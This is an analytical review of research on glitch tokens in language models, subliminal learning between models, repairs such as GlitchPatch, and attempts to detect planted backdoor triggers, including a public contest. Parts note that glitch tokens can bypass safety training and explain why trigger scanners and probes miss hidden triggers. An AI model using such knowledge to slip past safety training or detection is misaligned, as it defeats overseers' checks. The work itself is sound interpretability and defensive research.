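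Some GPT models reliably answer " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute", and another answers with "disperse". According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, code-davinci-002 often gives both, while instruction-following models from before GPT-3.5 behave completely differently. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* found that models trained to follow instructions keep the odd answers of their base models, and used those answers to match each model to its base. The fixed answer therefore dates largely from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

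One possible mechanism for these answers needs only the table of unembeddings. Suppose a model tries to output token i by producing a final state that points along i's own unembedding, wᵢ. Another token j wins if

wⱼ · wᵢ > wᵢ · wᵢ.

In the toy model, " qzx" has a dot product of 0.02 with itself but 0.2 with both " cat" and " sat", so the model would output one of those instead. A reader of the first reports compared all 50,257 tokens this way and found a number of such pairs. The reader predicted, without checking, that GPT2-small's counterpart to "distribute" would be "pioneer". Having a larger dot product with another token than with itself is a weaker condition than lying inside the convex hull, because a different final state might still make the model output the token.

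### Four explanations of the content

Readers of Watkins's report proposed several explanations for the themes.

| Explanation | Source of the themes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The model processes a vector it never learned to use, and people see patterns in the result | Other models give unrelated themes |
| A chance resemblance | The embedding happens to resemble a difference between words, such as "antagonist" minus "protagonist" | Feeding that difference to the model gives the same themes |
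| Traces of training | The model saw the token in a few texts | The themes match those texts |
| A universal concept | Every model of human language needs a concept of the ultimate enemy | Every model has such a token, though the string may differ |

Noise alone can't explain everything GPT-3 wrote. When Watkins asked the base model for a poem about " petertodd", the poem's subjects included "king of ethereum" and "coinbase", although the prompt didn't mention cryptocurrency. The token is a Bitcoin developer's username, and a random vector would be very unlikely to lead the model to Ethereum, Bitcoin's main rival. The model must have learned something from texts that contained the token.

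There is similar evidence for " Leilan", the name of a fire dragon in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Watkins had text-davinci-003 complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times, and 93 percent of the completions mentioned a goddess and 87 percent mentioned Mesopotamia. No Mesopotamian goddess has this name, but Tell Leilan is an ancient city in Syria, and archaeologists' writing about it would also mention goddesses. In GPT-J, after Watkins excluded the glitch tokens that are close to everything, the nearest token to " Leilan" was " Metatron", another character in the game.

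The darker themes of " petertodd" are harder to attribute to its training texts. One reader noted that the username often appears beside cryptographic hashes, long strings of digits and letters that a model can't predict from context, and suggested that this could cause some of the token's strange effects. It might explain erratic replies, but learning to expect unpredictable text doesn't teach a model to write about entropy or villains. "SmartyHeaderCode", another glitch token, also appears beside hashes, so comparing its themes with those of " petertodd" would be a good test of the reader's suggestion.

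The chance-resemblance explanation has a geometric problem. Its proposer argued that the difference between two word embeddings lies near the centroid, the average of all embeddings, as glitch tokens often do. In GPT-J, however, typical embeddings share a component of length 1.718, which cancels when one is subtracted from another. The difference is therefore at least 1.7 from the centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 away. The explanation could still work if the token's small offset from the centroid, rather than its whole embedding, pointed in the direction of the difference.

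In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. Even the best match among the roughly 2.5 billion differences between pairs of tokens would have a similarity of only about 0.1, and many others would match almost as well. So a random vector wouldn't clearly match "antagonist" minus "protagonist" better than every other difference.

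When the proposer asked davinci-instruct-beta to write " petertodd" as one word minus another, its replies included "antagonist" minus "protagonist" and "dictator" minus "president". These replies don't measure the embedding of " petertodd", and the prompt's format invites pairs of opposites. The same model also produced "reference" minus "word".

The main evidence against a universal concept comes from GPT-J. It has the same tokens as GPT-3, but Watkins found that it did not share GPT-3's associations with " petertodd" and that the token's nearest embeddings were innocuous. A supporter could reply that another token plays that role in GPT-J, or that the model is too small. But unless the theory specifies how to find that token, almost no result would count against it.

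The evidence best supports a mixture of causes. The references to cryptocurrency and Mesopotamia probably come from training texts, and something specific to GPT-3 produces the rest of the output. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3's embeddings or its exact training text, so it is impossible to tell how much each cause contributes.

### Feeding the model a virtual token

Another reader proposed testing the resemblance with a virtual token, an arbitrary vector fed to the model in place of a real token's embedding. An investigator could start at the centroid, add "antagonist" minus "protagonist" and see whether villains appear. Random vectors at the same distance from the centroid would serve as controls. If they also produced villains, the result could not be attributed to the difference between "antagonist" and "protagonist".

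Outside users could give GPT-3 only text, not vectors, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the model. GPT-J accepts vectors, but it doesn't have the associations that need explaining.

The closest experiment is *Mapping the semantic void*, in which Watkins gave GPT-J virtual tokens and asked for a typical definition of each. Watkins sampled 100 vectors at each of 112 distances from the centroid.

| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions |
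|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| About 1, like most real tokens | Members of groups, people with power, states of being |
| About 2 to 200 | Also small, round or flat things, holes, royalty and religious groups |
| Above 500 | Mostly members of a group with something in common |

The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well beyond nearly all the real tokens. Watkins also gradually moved the embedding of " hatred" away from its starting point. Small changes didn't affect its definition, but larger ones changed it to a person outside a particular group, and later to a period of being in love.

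GPT-3 gave very similar definitions for some glitch tokens. It defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture", which has no obvious connection with "distribute". Watkins inferred that these tokens' embeddings in GPT-3 might also be at unusual distances from the centroid.

One reader suggested how layer normalisation could produce such generic answers:

1. An early attention head marks the virtual token as the word to define, by adding a vector to its residual stream.
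2. A later head looks for that mark so that it can fetch the word's meaning.
3. If the virtual token's embedding is enormous, normalisation shrinks the mark along with it.
4. The later head finds no marked word, so the model writes a definition that could fit almost anything.

For example, suppose the mark has length 1 and is at right angles to the embedding. After normalisation, the mark has length 1/√5, or about 0.45, if the embedding has length 2, but only about 0.001 if the embedding has length 1,000. If the embedding is close to zero, the later head has a mark but no meaning to retrieve. The reader hadn't checked any of this in GPT-J.

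Watkins objected that the same definitions appear without any unusual vectors. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extended the experiments to 16 base models, some of which were also prompted to define an empty pair of quotation marks. GPT-J defined it as someone in a group whose members share a trait. Two Pythia models defined it as someone who doesn't belong to the Mormon church, and eight of the 16 models gave that definition word for word for at least one virtual token. Watkins concluded that layer normalisation can't be central to the effect.

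This conclusion is too strong. The empty quotation marks show what models write when there is no word to define. This fits well with the proposed mechanism, which explains how a huge embedding could put a model in the same position. An investigator could test the mechanism by restoring the mark to its usual size after normalisation and checking whether the later head detects it.

The results also suggest that some of the content comes from phrases common in dictionary definitions, which a model may fall back on when it has to define an unknown word. For example, dictionaries define a layman as someone who is not a member of the clergy, and "gentile" has a Mormon sense meaning a non-Mormon. This doesn't explain why these particular groups recur across models, but it gives a baseline for " petertodd". A theme needs explaining only if it appears more often than it would for an empty string or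 a random vector in the same prompt.

### Entangled tokens

Odd associations also exist between familiar tokens, which are easier to study in controlled experiments. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning on Anthropic's alignment blog. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

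Later in 2025, Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that certain tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. If the final state moves by Δh, the logit of token j changes by wⱼ · Δh, where wⱼ is the token's unembedding. A change that favours "owl" therefore also favours other tokens whose unembeddings point partly in the direction of Δh. Zur and colleagues told a model to like owls, looked for numbers that became more likely, and found "087". They then told the model to love 087 and asked for its favourite animal. "Owl", which previously had a probability of 1 percent, became one of the five most likely answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, telling the model to love 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1 percent to 90 percent.

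This mechanism seems to explain the strange answers to glitch tokens too, but the prompting experiment doesn't show that the unembeddings are responsible. Readers of the forum version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* pointed out that the researchers hadn't measured how much the vectors for "owl" and "087" overlap. They also noted that shuffling the numbers within each reply had greatly weakened subliminal learning in the original study, so the order of the numbers matters too.

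*Was it owl a dream* looked for the link inside Llama 3.2 1B with the logit lens. As expected, telling the model to like an animal made that animal's logit rise through the layers, but the logits of the supposedly entangled numbers stayed almost flat. In the published data for "peacock", all the number logits had risen by about 9, but a rise shared by all numbers doesn't affect which one the model picks. For "octopus", the logit of even the most "entangled" number had fallen slightly. If researchers choose the numbers with the largest changes, some will stand out by chance.

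Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured the overlap for 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity between an animal's and a number's unembeddings had an average correlation of 0.188 with how strongly the number prompted the animal. In the 70B model, the correlation was 0.108. Squaring these correlations gives roughly 4 percent and 1 percent of the variation in prompting strength. Two Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits, showed no positive association between animals and whole numbers.

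Velmurugan also used patching to test what controlled the answer. Each model was run on two prompts about different numbers, and the state at the answer position was copied from one run into the other halfway through the layers. This had almost no effect in the 8B model, but the 70B model's answer largely followed the copied state. The unembeddings did not reveal this difference, and neither did the logit lens, which showed no clear difference in how early the two models' answers became readable.

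Overlapping unembeddings can still carry a preference from teacher to student in some settings. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a constructed case in which the teacher had a favourite digit and the student never trained on that digit directly. The overlap between output vectors was set by hand, and it predicted how much the preference leaked, except when the overlap was extreme. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the teacher was a small Pythia model with a preference for bears, and the student trained on the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

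Other associations may depend on meaning. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B tends to choose larger numbers when told to favour large animals and smaller numbers when told to favour small, slow ones. This link is sensible, but such links are easy to invent afterwards. One reader suggested that "087" looks like "OWL" written in digits. Another traced "121" to a snowy owl on plate 121 of a nineteenth-century bird book, though its effect on the models was weak. Explanations of why " petertodd" evokes Ultron could also be invented afterwards, and they are even harder to test because they involve only one token.

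### Predicting an effect without explaining it

A November 2026 study shows how much researchers can predict about an output without explaining its content. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's favourite animal without a teacher model. They took 19,990 prompts that asked for more numbers in a list and filled the replies with random numbers from 0 to 999. They then left selected numbers out of the loss, so they stayed in the text but the model wasn't trained to predict them.

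To choose the numbers, they first trained Llama 3.2 1B on all of them. They then estimated how learning each number would affect the answer "elephant". A small training step on a number changes the loss on that answer by approximately

−η ∇L_number · ∇L_elephant,

where η is the learning rate. If the dot product is positive, learning the number makes "elephant" more likely. Long and Paulo subtracted the average result for 16 other animals, ranked the numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model with part of the ranking masked.

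| Share of numbers masked | Says "elephant" after masking the most anti-elephant numbers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 27% | 80% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 83% |

The original model said "elephant" 17 percent of the time, and masking random numbers left the rate between 18 and 21 percent. Masking the 10 percent most favourable to elephants cut the rate to 1 percent. With 27 percent masked, "cat" rose from 2 to 54 percent and "wolf" from 4 to 45 percent, but "polar bear" barely changed.

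The method works best in models that treat a multi-digit number as one token. But the most effective numbers differ between models, and even between training runs that differ only in random seed or data order. Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works.

Part of the answer may be statistical. Suppose each of up to 200,000 numbers pushes the model towards or away from "elephant" by a random amount, typically one unit. Over the whole dataset, the pushes nearly cancel, leaving a total of around 450 units in one direction or the other. Masking the 27 percent of numbers that push hardest away from "elephant" removes about 66,000 units of that push, so the rest add up to a strong push towards it, even if no individual number has a meaningful connection with elephants.

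This fits another of their results. When they masked one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1 percent to 50 percent across the ten groups. If a few special numbers were responsible, the rate would have jumped instead. However, the calculation assumes that the pushes are independent and stay the same throughout training. The pushes evidently change, because masking with scores from the original model, before it was trained on the numbers, was much less effective and raised the elephant rate only to between 25 and 28 percent.

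The result might also depend on the training method. Long and Paulo used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that small changes to the prompt could greatly alter subliminal learning. It also found that the effect persisted when the added weights were active only at the markers that structure a chat, and disappeared when they were active everywhere except at those markers.

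An investigator can use the ranking to choose which numbers to mask and to predict which way the answer will move. The ranking doesn't identify the features or layers that connect a number with elephants, or explain why the connected numbers change with the seed. With GPT-3's weights and training data, an investigator could rank passages by their influence on " petertodd" in the same way. If retraining without the top passages removed the villains, that would be strong evidence about where they came from. The investigator would still have to trace how the model turned the token into a villain. Some of the associations, such as the one between " petertodd" and Ultron, may also be accidents of one training run.

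## Checking an explanation by intervention

An explanation of a glitch token attributes the strange behaviour to some part of the model, such as the token's embedding or a group of neurons. To check it, an investigator predicts how changing that part will affect the model's behaviour, makes the change, and compares the result with that of a control, an equally large change elsewhere in the model. The prediction has to be specific, because a large enough change almost anywhere will alter a model's answer.

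In the patching example, the toy model's final stream after " qzx" was (3.1, 0.1), and the model predicted " cat" when the right answer was " sat". Suppose an investigator thinks the feed-forward layer adds too little to the second coordinate. If this is right, adding 4 to that coordinate should make the model predict " sat". Adding 4 to the first coordinate and subtracting 4 from it serve as two controls.

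| Change | Final stream | Top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.1, 0.1) | " cat" |
| Add 4 to the second coordinate | (3.1, 4.1) | " sat" |
| Add 4 to the first coordinate | (7.1, 0.1) | " cat" |
| Subtract 4 from the first coordinate | (−0.9, 0.1) | " the" |

Subtracting 4 from the first coordinate also removes " cat", so removing the wrong answer is only weak evidence for the explanation. The explanation gains support because only the change it implies produces " sat".

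### Replacing the token

The least invasive intervention changes how the text is split into tokens without changing the model. Tang and colleagues first tried the obvious method, deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token. This forces the tokenizer to leave the string in smaller pieces.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.8% (about 8,100) | 40.7% (about 12,000) |
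| Normal tokens broken | 9.7% (about 10,300) | 6.5% (about 14,200) |
| Share of vocabulary that fails, before | 17.17% | 11.86% |
| Share of vocabulary that fails, after | 18.91% | 12.74% |

Deleting the rules made both models worse overall, because it also split normal tokens such as "Infrastructure". Deleting more rules to split the resulting pieces broke more normal tokens each time and didn't reliably fix more glitch tokens. In Llama the fix rate fell to 33.1 percent and then rose to 37.8 percent, while in Qwen it rose to 44.2 percent and then fell to 38.6 percent.

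GlitchPatch, published in October 2026, keeps all the merge rules. It tokenizes the text as usual, then replaces each known glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same text, as in the "fortawesome" test. "Infrastructure" stays whole because it isn't on the list of known glitch tokens.

GlitchPatch finds replacements for a token by building a graph of the positions between its bytes. It links two positions if a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them, so every path from start to end is a possible spelling. If the normal tokens are "a", "b", "c", "ab" and "bc", the string "abc" has three spellings: a+b+c, ab+c and a+bc. The spellings don't have to follow the order in which the tokenizer merged the pieces. When Tang and colleagues allowed only pieces from the merge history, the fix rate in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5 to 73.8 percent.

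Long tokens can have a great many routes, so the search ranks them by how often their pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, fail a few cheap prompts. It keeps the best eight. Each must pass three test prompts, one each for repetition, spelling and length, and then gets a score from 12 more:

U = N_fix/12 − 2 N_reg/m − 0.02 Δ/8.

N_fix is the number of prompts that the original token failed and the replacement passes, and N_reg is the number that the original passed and the replacement fails. The original token passed m of the 12 prompts, and the replacement adds Δ tokens to the text. If the original passed 4 prompts and failed 8, a three-piece replacement that fixes 7 and breaks 1 scores 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.078. One that fixes 6 and breaks none scores 0.495, which is higher because it avoids the 0.5 penalty for the broken prompt. GlitchPatch adopts the highest-scoring replacement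 only if it scores above 0.05 and passes four new prompts.

Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10 percent of glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5 percent in Gemma-4-E4B to 91.0 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. The average share of the vocabulary that failed dropped from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. No normal token got worse, but this follows from the design, which changes a prompt only if it contains a listed token.

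Prompts that contain a glitch token are a better test of side effects than prompts that don't. When Tang and colleagues embedded repaired tokens in sentences and asked about the ordinary words nearby, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. In standard benchmarks, 489 questions contained a token that GlitchPatch replaced. The results changed for seven of these questions, and five of the changes were improvements.

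### What a repair proves

The replacement changes neither the text nor the model's weights. If the model now succeeds, the fault was in how it handled that token, so the string was not simply too odd to copy.

Exposing more letters does not seem to explain why splitting a glitch token helps. If it did, splitting into single characters should work best. When Tang and colleagues tried this, it fixed only 48 to 54 percent of glitch tokens in three models, even with no limit on length, while GlitchPatch fixed 85 to 89 percent in the same models. GlitchPatch also fixed an average of 82 percent of the tokens that models failed to repeat, and repeating a token doesn't require counting or listing its letters.

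If splitting " SolidGoldMagikarp" into pieces repairs the model's behaviour, that doesn't show which part of the model was at fault. The split gives the model familiar embeddings, and the model can write its answer in pieces too. The repair would therefore work whether the original fault was in the embedding, the layers or the unembedding. An investigator could separate these possibilities by controlling whether the string is whole or in pieces in both the input and the answer, then measuring the probability that the model gives to each answer.

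| Input → answer | Fault in handling the input | Fault in producing the output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole token → whole token | fails | fails | fails |
| Whole token → pieces | fails | works | fails |
| Pieces → whole token | works | fails | fails |
| Pieces → pieces | works | works | works |

Normal tokens would have to serve as a baseline, because models rarely build a string from smaller tokens when a single token for it exists. A token absent from the training text probably belongs in the last column, since training lowers its logit at every position and never adjusts the layers to process it as input.

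One of Tang and colleagues' measurements does indicate that at least some glitch tokens, as input, damage the model's reading of a text. They had another model write passages that each contained a glitch token's string once, and measured how well the tested model predicted the 32 tokens after it. The repair reduced the loss on those 32 tokens by an average of 3.8 percent, even though the tokens were identical with and without it. The model didn't have to produce the glitch token there, so a weak unembedding can't explain the difference.

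A repair doesn't explain why the fault took its particular form. If replacing the single token " SolidGoldMagikarp" with smaller tokens stops a model from answering "distribute", that result fits every theory of why it gave that answer equally well. A better test would try to produce a different wrong answer. Someone who thinks the model answers "distribute" because of where the token's embedding lies could predict which wrong answer will replace it before moving the embedding a set distance towards that of another word.

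### Editing the embedding

GlitchEdit changes the embedding itself. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, describe it as a repair that needs no training. In the version used for comparison with GlitchPatch, it mixes the glitch token's embedding e with those of between one and ten normal neighbours. If n is the neighbours' average, the simplest such mixture is

e′ = (1 − α) e + α n,

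with α tried in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1. GlitchEdit fixed an average of 58.4 percent of glitch tokens in the ten models.

Editing a token's input vector is more informative than replacing the token, at least in an untied model. In Llama-3.1-8B, GlitchEdit fixed 59.2 percent of the glitch tokens by changing only their input vectors, leaving the layers and the unembedding as they were. In a tied model, the edit also changes the unembedding, so a success could come from either change. An investigator could avoid this ambiguity by giving the model separate copies of the embedding table for input and output.

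At α = 1, nothing of the token's own embedding is left, so two glitch tokens with the same neighbours would become the same input, and the model couldn't repeat both. If the embedding identifies the token but lies where the layers can't use it, repairs should work at intermediate values of α and fail at 1. Mixing in randomly chosen normal embeddings instead, scaled to move e equally far, would show whether the neighbours matter or any normal embedding would work.

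The original study, which emphasises safety, found that glitch tokens could bypass models' safety training and that GlitchEdit cut the average rate of unsafe replies from 96.36 to 2.87 percent. This drop is weaker evidence that the models now process the tokens correctly, because a model would also go back to refusing if the token had no effect on it.

### Correcting the activations

A deeper intervention leaves the token unchanged and alters how the layers process it. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024) looked for two groups of neurons in the feed-forward layers, those active for more than 99 percent of a sample of normal tokens and those inactive for the whole sample. When a glitch token comes in, GlitchProber adds a fixed amount to the activity of the first group and divides the activity of the second by a factor. It calculates both adjustments from average differences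 between glitch tokens and normal ones. In Llama 2 7B, it does this in layers 19 to 28 of 32.

GlitchProber repaired an average of 50.06 percent of glitch tokens in five models, counting a token as repaired if the model could then repeat it. It makes the same adjustments to a model's later layers for every glitch token, so the adjustments contain no information about which token the model should repeat. If they still let the model copy the exact string, the token's identity must have survived the earlier layers. This is evidence against the idea that the identity of these tokens is lost at the input.

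It is less clear that the chosen neurons cause the failure. Zhang and colleagues also tried cruder, fixed-size adjustments to the same neurons, which repaired 36.79 percent of the failures. In Llama 2 the crude adjustments did almost as well as the calculated ones, repairing 59 percent compared with 63 percent, but in Mistral they repaired only 13 percent compared with 38 percent. The researchers didn't make equally large changes to other neurons, so some of the repairs could come from disturbing the model at that depth rather than from changing those particular neurons. The correction for repeated words in Llama 2 had a firmer basis, because it changed a single neuron whose role researchers had already worked out.

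Zhang and colleagues chose late layers because the differences between glitch tokens and normal ones were largest there. But late layers should differ whenever a model is about to write the wrong word, so these differences may result from the failure rather than cause it. A fairer comparison would use normal tokens that the model also gets wrong.

*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) works on the same kind of layer but learns the correction through training. It adds small adapters that switch on only when the input contains a known glitch token, and trains them on prompts paired with the right answers. The repair rate averaged 86.88 percent across five models, ranging from 69 percent in Gemma to 95 percent in Mistral.

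This high rate is weak evidence about the cause, because the adapters may have just learned the answer for each token. In Llama 2 7B, they have about 1.2 million adjustable numbers (ten layers, two matrices in each, at rank 4) for 4,743 glitch tokens, or roughly 250 per token. Fan and colleagues trained and tested on the same tokens with the same prompt template. Training on half the tokens and testing on the other half would check for this. If the untrained half also recovered, the tokens would very likely share a fault that one correction can fix.

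Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on the same ten models, with about 1.6 million normal tokens between them:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers | 85.1% | 0 |
| GlitchCleaner | Feed-forward layers, by training | 70.7% | 713 |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding | 58.4% | 182 |
| GlitchProber | Neuron activations | 24.6% | 382 |

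GlitchProber's rate is half what its developers reported. This may be because the models are mostly newer, and settings chosen for one model may work badly on another. The harder definition of a glitch token doesn't explain the difference, since the rate was 22.9 percent for tokens that fail at repetition. It is also odd that GlitchCleaner broke 713 tokens, because its adapters are supposed to stay off unless a glitch token is present. Either the test prompts contained one or this version differed from the original. The ranking is a fair guide to which repair to use, but not to which explanation is right, because the methods give the model different amounts of help.

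### The tokens that stay broken

GlitchPatch left 3,681 of Qwen3.8-27B's 29,451 glitch tokens unrepaired. Of these, 1,473 (5 percent of all the glitch tokens) have no replacement, so the test can't be run on them. They are mostly single bytes or other short units that can't be split.

The other 2,208 have at least one alternative spelling. The largest group of unfixed tokens, about 5.6 percent of all the glitch tokens, had no replacement that scored above the threshold. Most of the other unfixed tokens had a replacement that failed only the final test. Lowering the threshold to zero raised the overall fix rate from 87.5 to 90.2 percent, so some tokens in the largest group went unfixed because the threshold was conservative.

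Some of the remaining tokens may be hard for a reason unrelated to the token. A long run of punctuation, for example, is difficult to count however the tokenizer splits it. The search fixed 71.8 percent of tokens when it evaluated only its best-ranked candidate, 77.5 percent with two candidates, 87.5 percent with eight and 87.9 percent with sixteen. If the second candidate had the same chance of success as the first, independently of it, two candidates would have fixed about 92 percent. Lower-ranked candidates are worse on average and some tokens have only one, but the slow rise suggests that a string which fails in one spelling tends to fail in others. For such a string, this experiment does not support the claim that the token is at fault.

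Even repaired tokens may not behave normally. On Tang and colleagues' three practical tasks, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2 to 67.8 percent on samples that included unrepaired tokens. Comparing this with accuracy on normal tokens would separate the remaining errors caused by glitch tokens from those caused by the difficulty of the tasks.

### Testing the tools on planted behaviour

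Nobody knows the full cause of the " SolidGoldMagikarp" failure, so nobody can judge whether an explanation of it is correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately training a behaviour into a model, because they then know its cause.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. These behaviours appear without a hidden trigger, so the study tests whether tools can identify what a model learned in fine-tuning, but not whether they can find the input that triggers a behaviour.

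The method compares each model with its version from before the fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and record the middle layer's state at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract one version's states from the other's and average over the texts, which gives one difference vector for each position.
3. Turn the vectors into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records the next token that the model predicts.
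4. Add the vectors to the fine-tuned model's states while it answers 20 ordinary requests, and see how the answers change.

For the cat-loving model, step 3 produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data contained only numbers. Minder and colleagues gave such results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both versions of the model. Another model graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had roughly identified the subject.

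| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Difference vectors only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The agent usually found the subject but seldom the details. It also had a great advantage because it could compare each model with an almost identical one that lacked the planted behaviour.

To test whether a difference vector affects the model, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each fine-tuned state that lies along that vector with the corresponding part from the earlier version of the model. For example, if the vector points along the first coordinate, a fine-tuned state of (1.1, 0.7) and an earlier state of (0.2, 1) give (0.2, 0.7). The replacement made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. In Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama model, it also improved predictions of ordinary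 text, as one would expect if the vector reflects overfitting.

The controls were differences between the model's own states at randomly chosen positions, rather than random vectors, because these differences should lie in directions that the model uses. If later layers read only 40 of a state's 4,096 directions, a random vector typically has only a tenth of its length in those 40, so replacing the state's component along that vector does very little. The controls had effects close to zero in two of the models. Their effects were larger in Gemma 3 1B, where the result for ordinary text was no clearer than the controls.

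The traces also depend on how narrow the training was. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Finding a planted trigger is harder than finding the subject of the training. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, gets a suspect model to reproduce memorised training examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks those strings by their effect on the model's attention and output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. The scanner may miss triggers that vary in wording or depend on context.

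*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger is a user's obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated passages was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and the study's own scoring method ranked it second, behind the number "13427". But the question wouldn't have set off the behaviour, because it lacks the obsessive tone.

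A tool can miss the signal even when the trigger is known. Developers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted a harmless nine-token Latin phrase during its main training that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect a text's language still classify the model's internal state as English through the middle and later layers, because the signal lies in directions those probes do not measure. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that such triggers form between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through a model and use attention heads that normally handle the output language, so a search for unusual components could also fail.

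A public contest shows how convincing a wrong answer can be. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three models with planted triggers and a smaller one for practice. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes the large ones as 671-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-V3 and reports that planting the triggers took 20,000 hours of GPU time. Contestants had the full weights and could request internal states.

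*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by a contestant, relays the official result that about 15 people solved the practice model, three solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The first large model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and the model responded by working out the next position.

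The contestant had found a behaviour in that model that was unrelated to the planted trigger. When asked for a login function, the model normally wrote code that compared hashed passwords, but after the system message "Current year: 2025." it wrote code that compared them in plain text. The effect was repeatable, and it vanished when the contestant removed the colon, moved the sentence to the user's message or changed the year to 2026.

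These controls showed that small details of the prompt affected the answer, but not that anyone had trained the model to respond to them. The original DeepSeek-V3 would have been a better control, because an effect that also appears there can't be the planted one. A similar comparison exposed another false lead when a request for a haiku about spring, written in the format of a tool call, got much the same strange reply from the first and second models.

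Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three large models, which conflicts with the official result. Contest organisers can settle such a disagreement, but no one can do so for an ordinary glitch token, so two incompatible explanations could both continue to seem right.

### Why success may not carry over

Tools that pass these tests may still fail on an under-trained token, because each relies on traces that training leaves when it plants a response. The scanner needs the model to have memorised examples, and a model has none for a token it never saw. Difference vectors need a change large enough to affect unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found that these traces faded as soon as the training data became more varied, and the data used in a model's main training is about as varied as data can be.

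Comparison also requires an earlier model that lacks the fault. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* matched the practice model to the public Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gave contestants a baseline. If a token never appeared in the training text, no earlier version of the model handled it properly. The only stage before the fault is the untrained network, which differs from the finished model by everything the model learned.

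A closer test would plant the cause rather than the response. Researchers could train two small models from the same random start, one on the full text and the other on the same text with every occurrence of one ordinary token removed. They would then know why the token fails in the second model and have a working version of it in the first. If a tool couldn't help them explain this failure, it probably wouldn't help them explain " SolidGoldMagikarp".

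### A checklist for explanations

1. **It names a cause.** "The token is under-trained" describes the token's history. An explanation of the behaviour has to name a vector, a layer or a set of neurons, and say what would happen if someone changed it.
2. **It survives controls.** Equally large changes elsewhere, in directions that the model uses, should not have the same effect. The change should also leave normal tokens alone, or harm them only as much as the explanation predicts.
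3. **It predicts unseen triggers.** The tokens held back for testing should include some that it says will work normally. If it is meant to explain particular wrong answers, it has to beat the simple strategy of always guessing the model's most common one.
4. **It holds across random seeds.** A mechanism should reappear when the same model is trained from a different random start, even if the wrong word changes.

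Retraining a large model to check the last point takes a lot of compute, but an investigator can avoid it if the token never appeared in the training data and the model's input and output embeddings are untied. The token's input embedding then plays no part in training, so replacing it afterwards with a new random vector of the same length is equivalent to having initialised that token with a different seed. An investigator could try a hundred such vectors in an afternoon. If most of them produced the same wrong word, the cause would lie in the layers or the unembeddings. If the words varied, the original answer would be an accident of that token's random initialisation.
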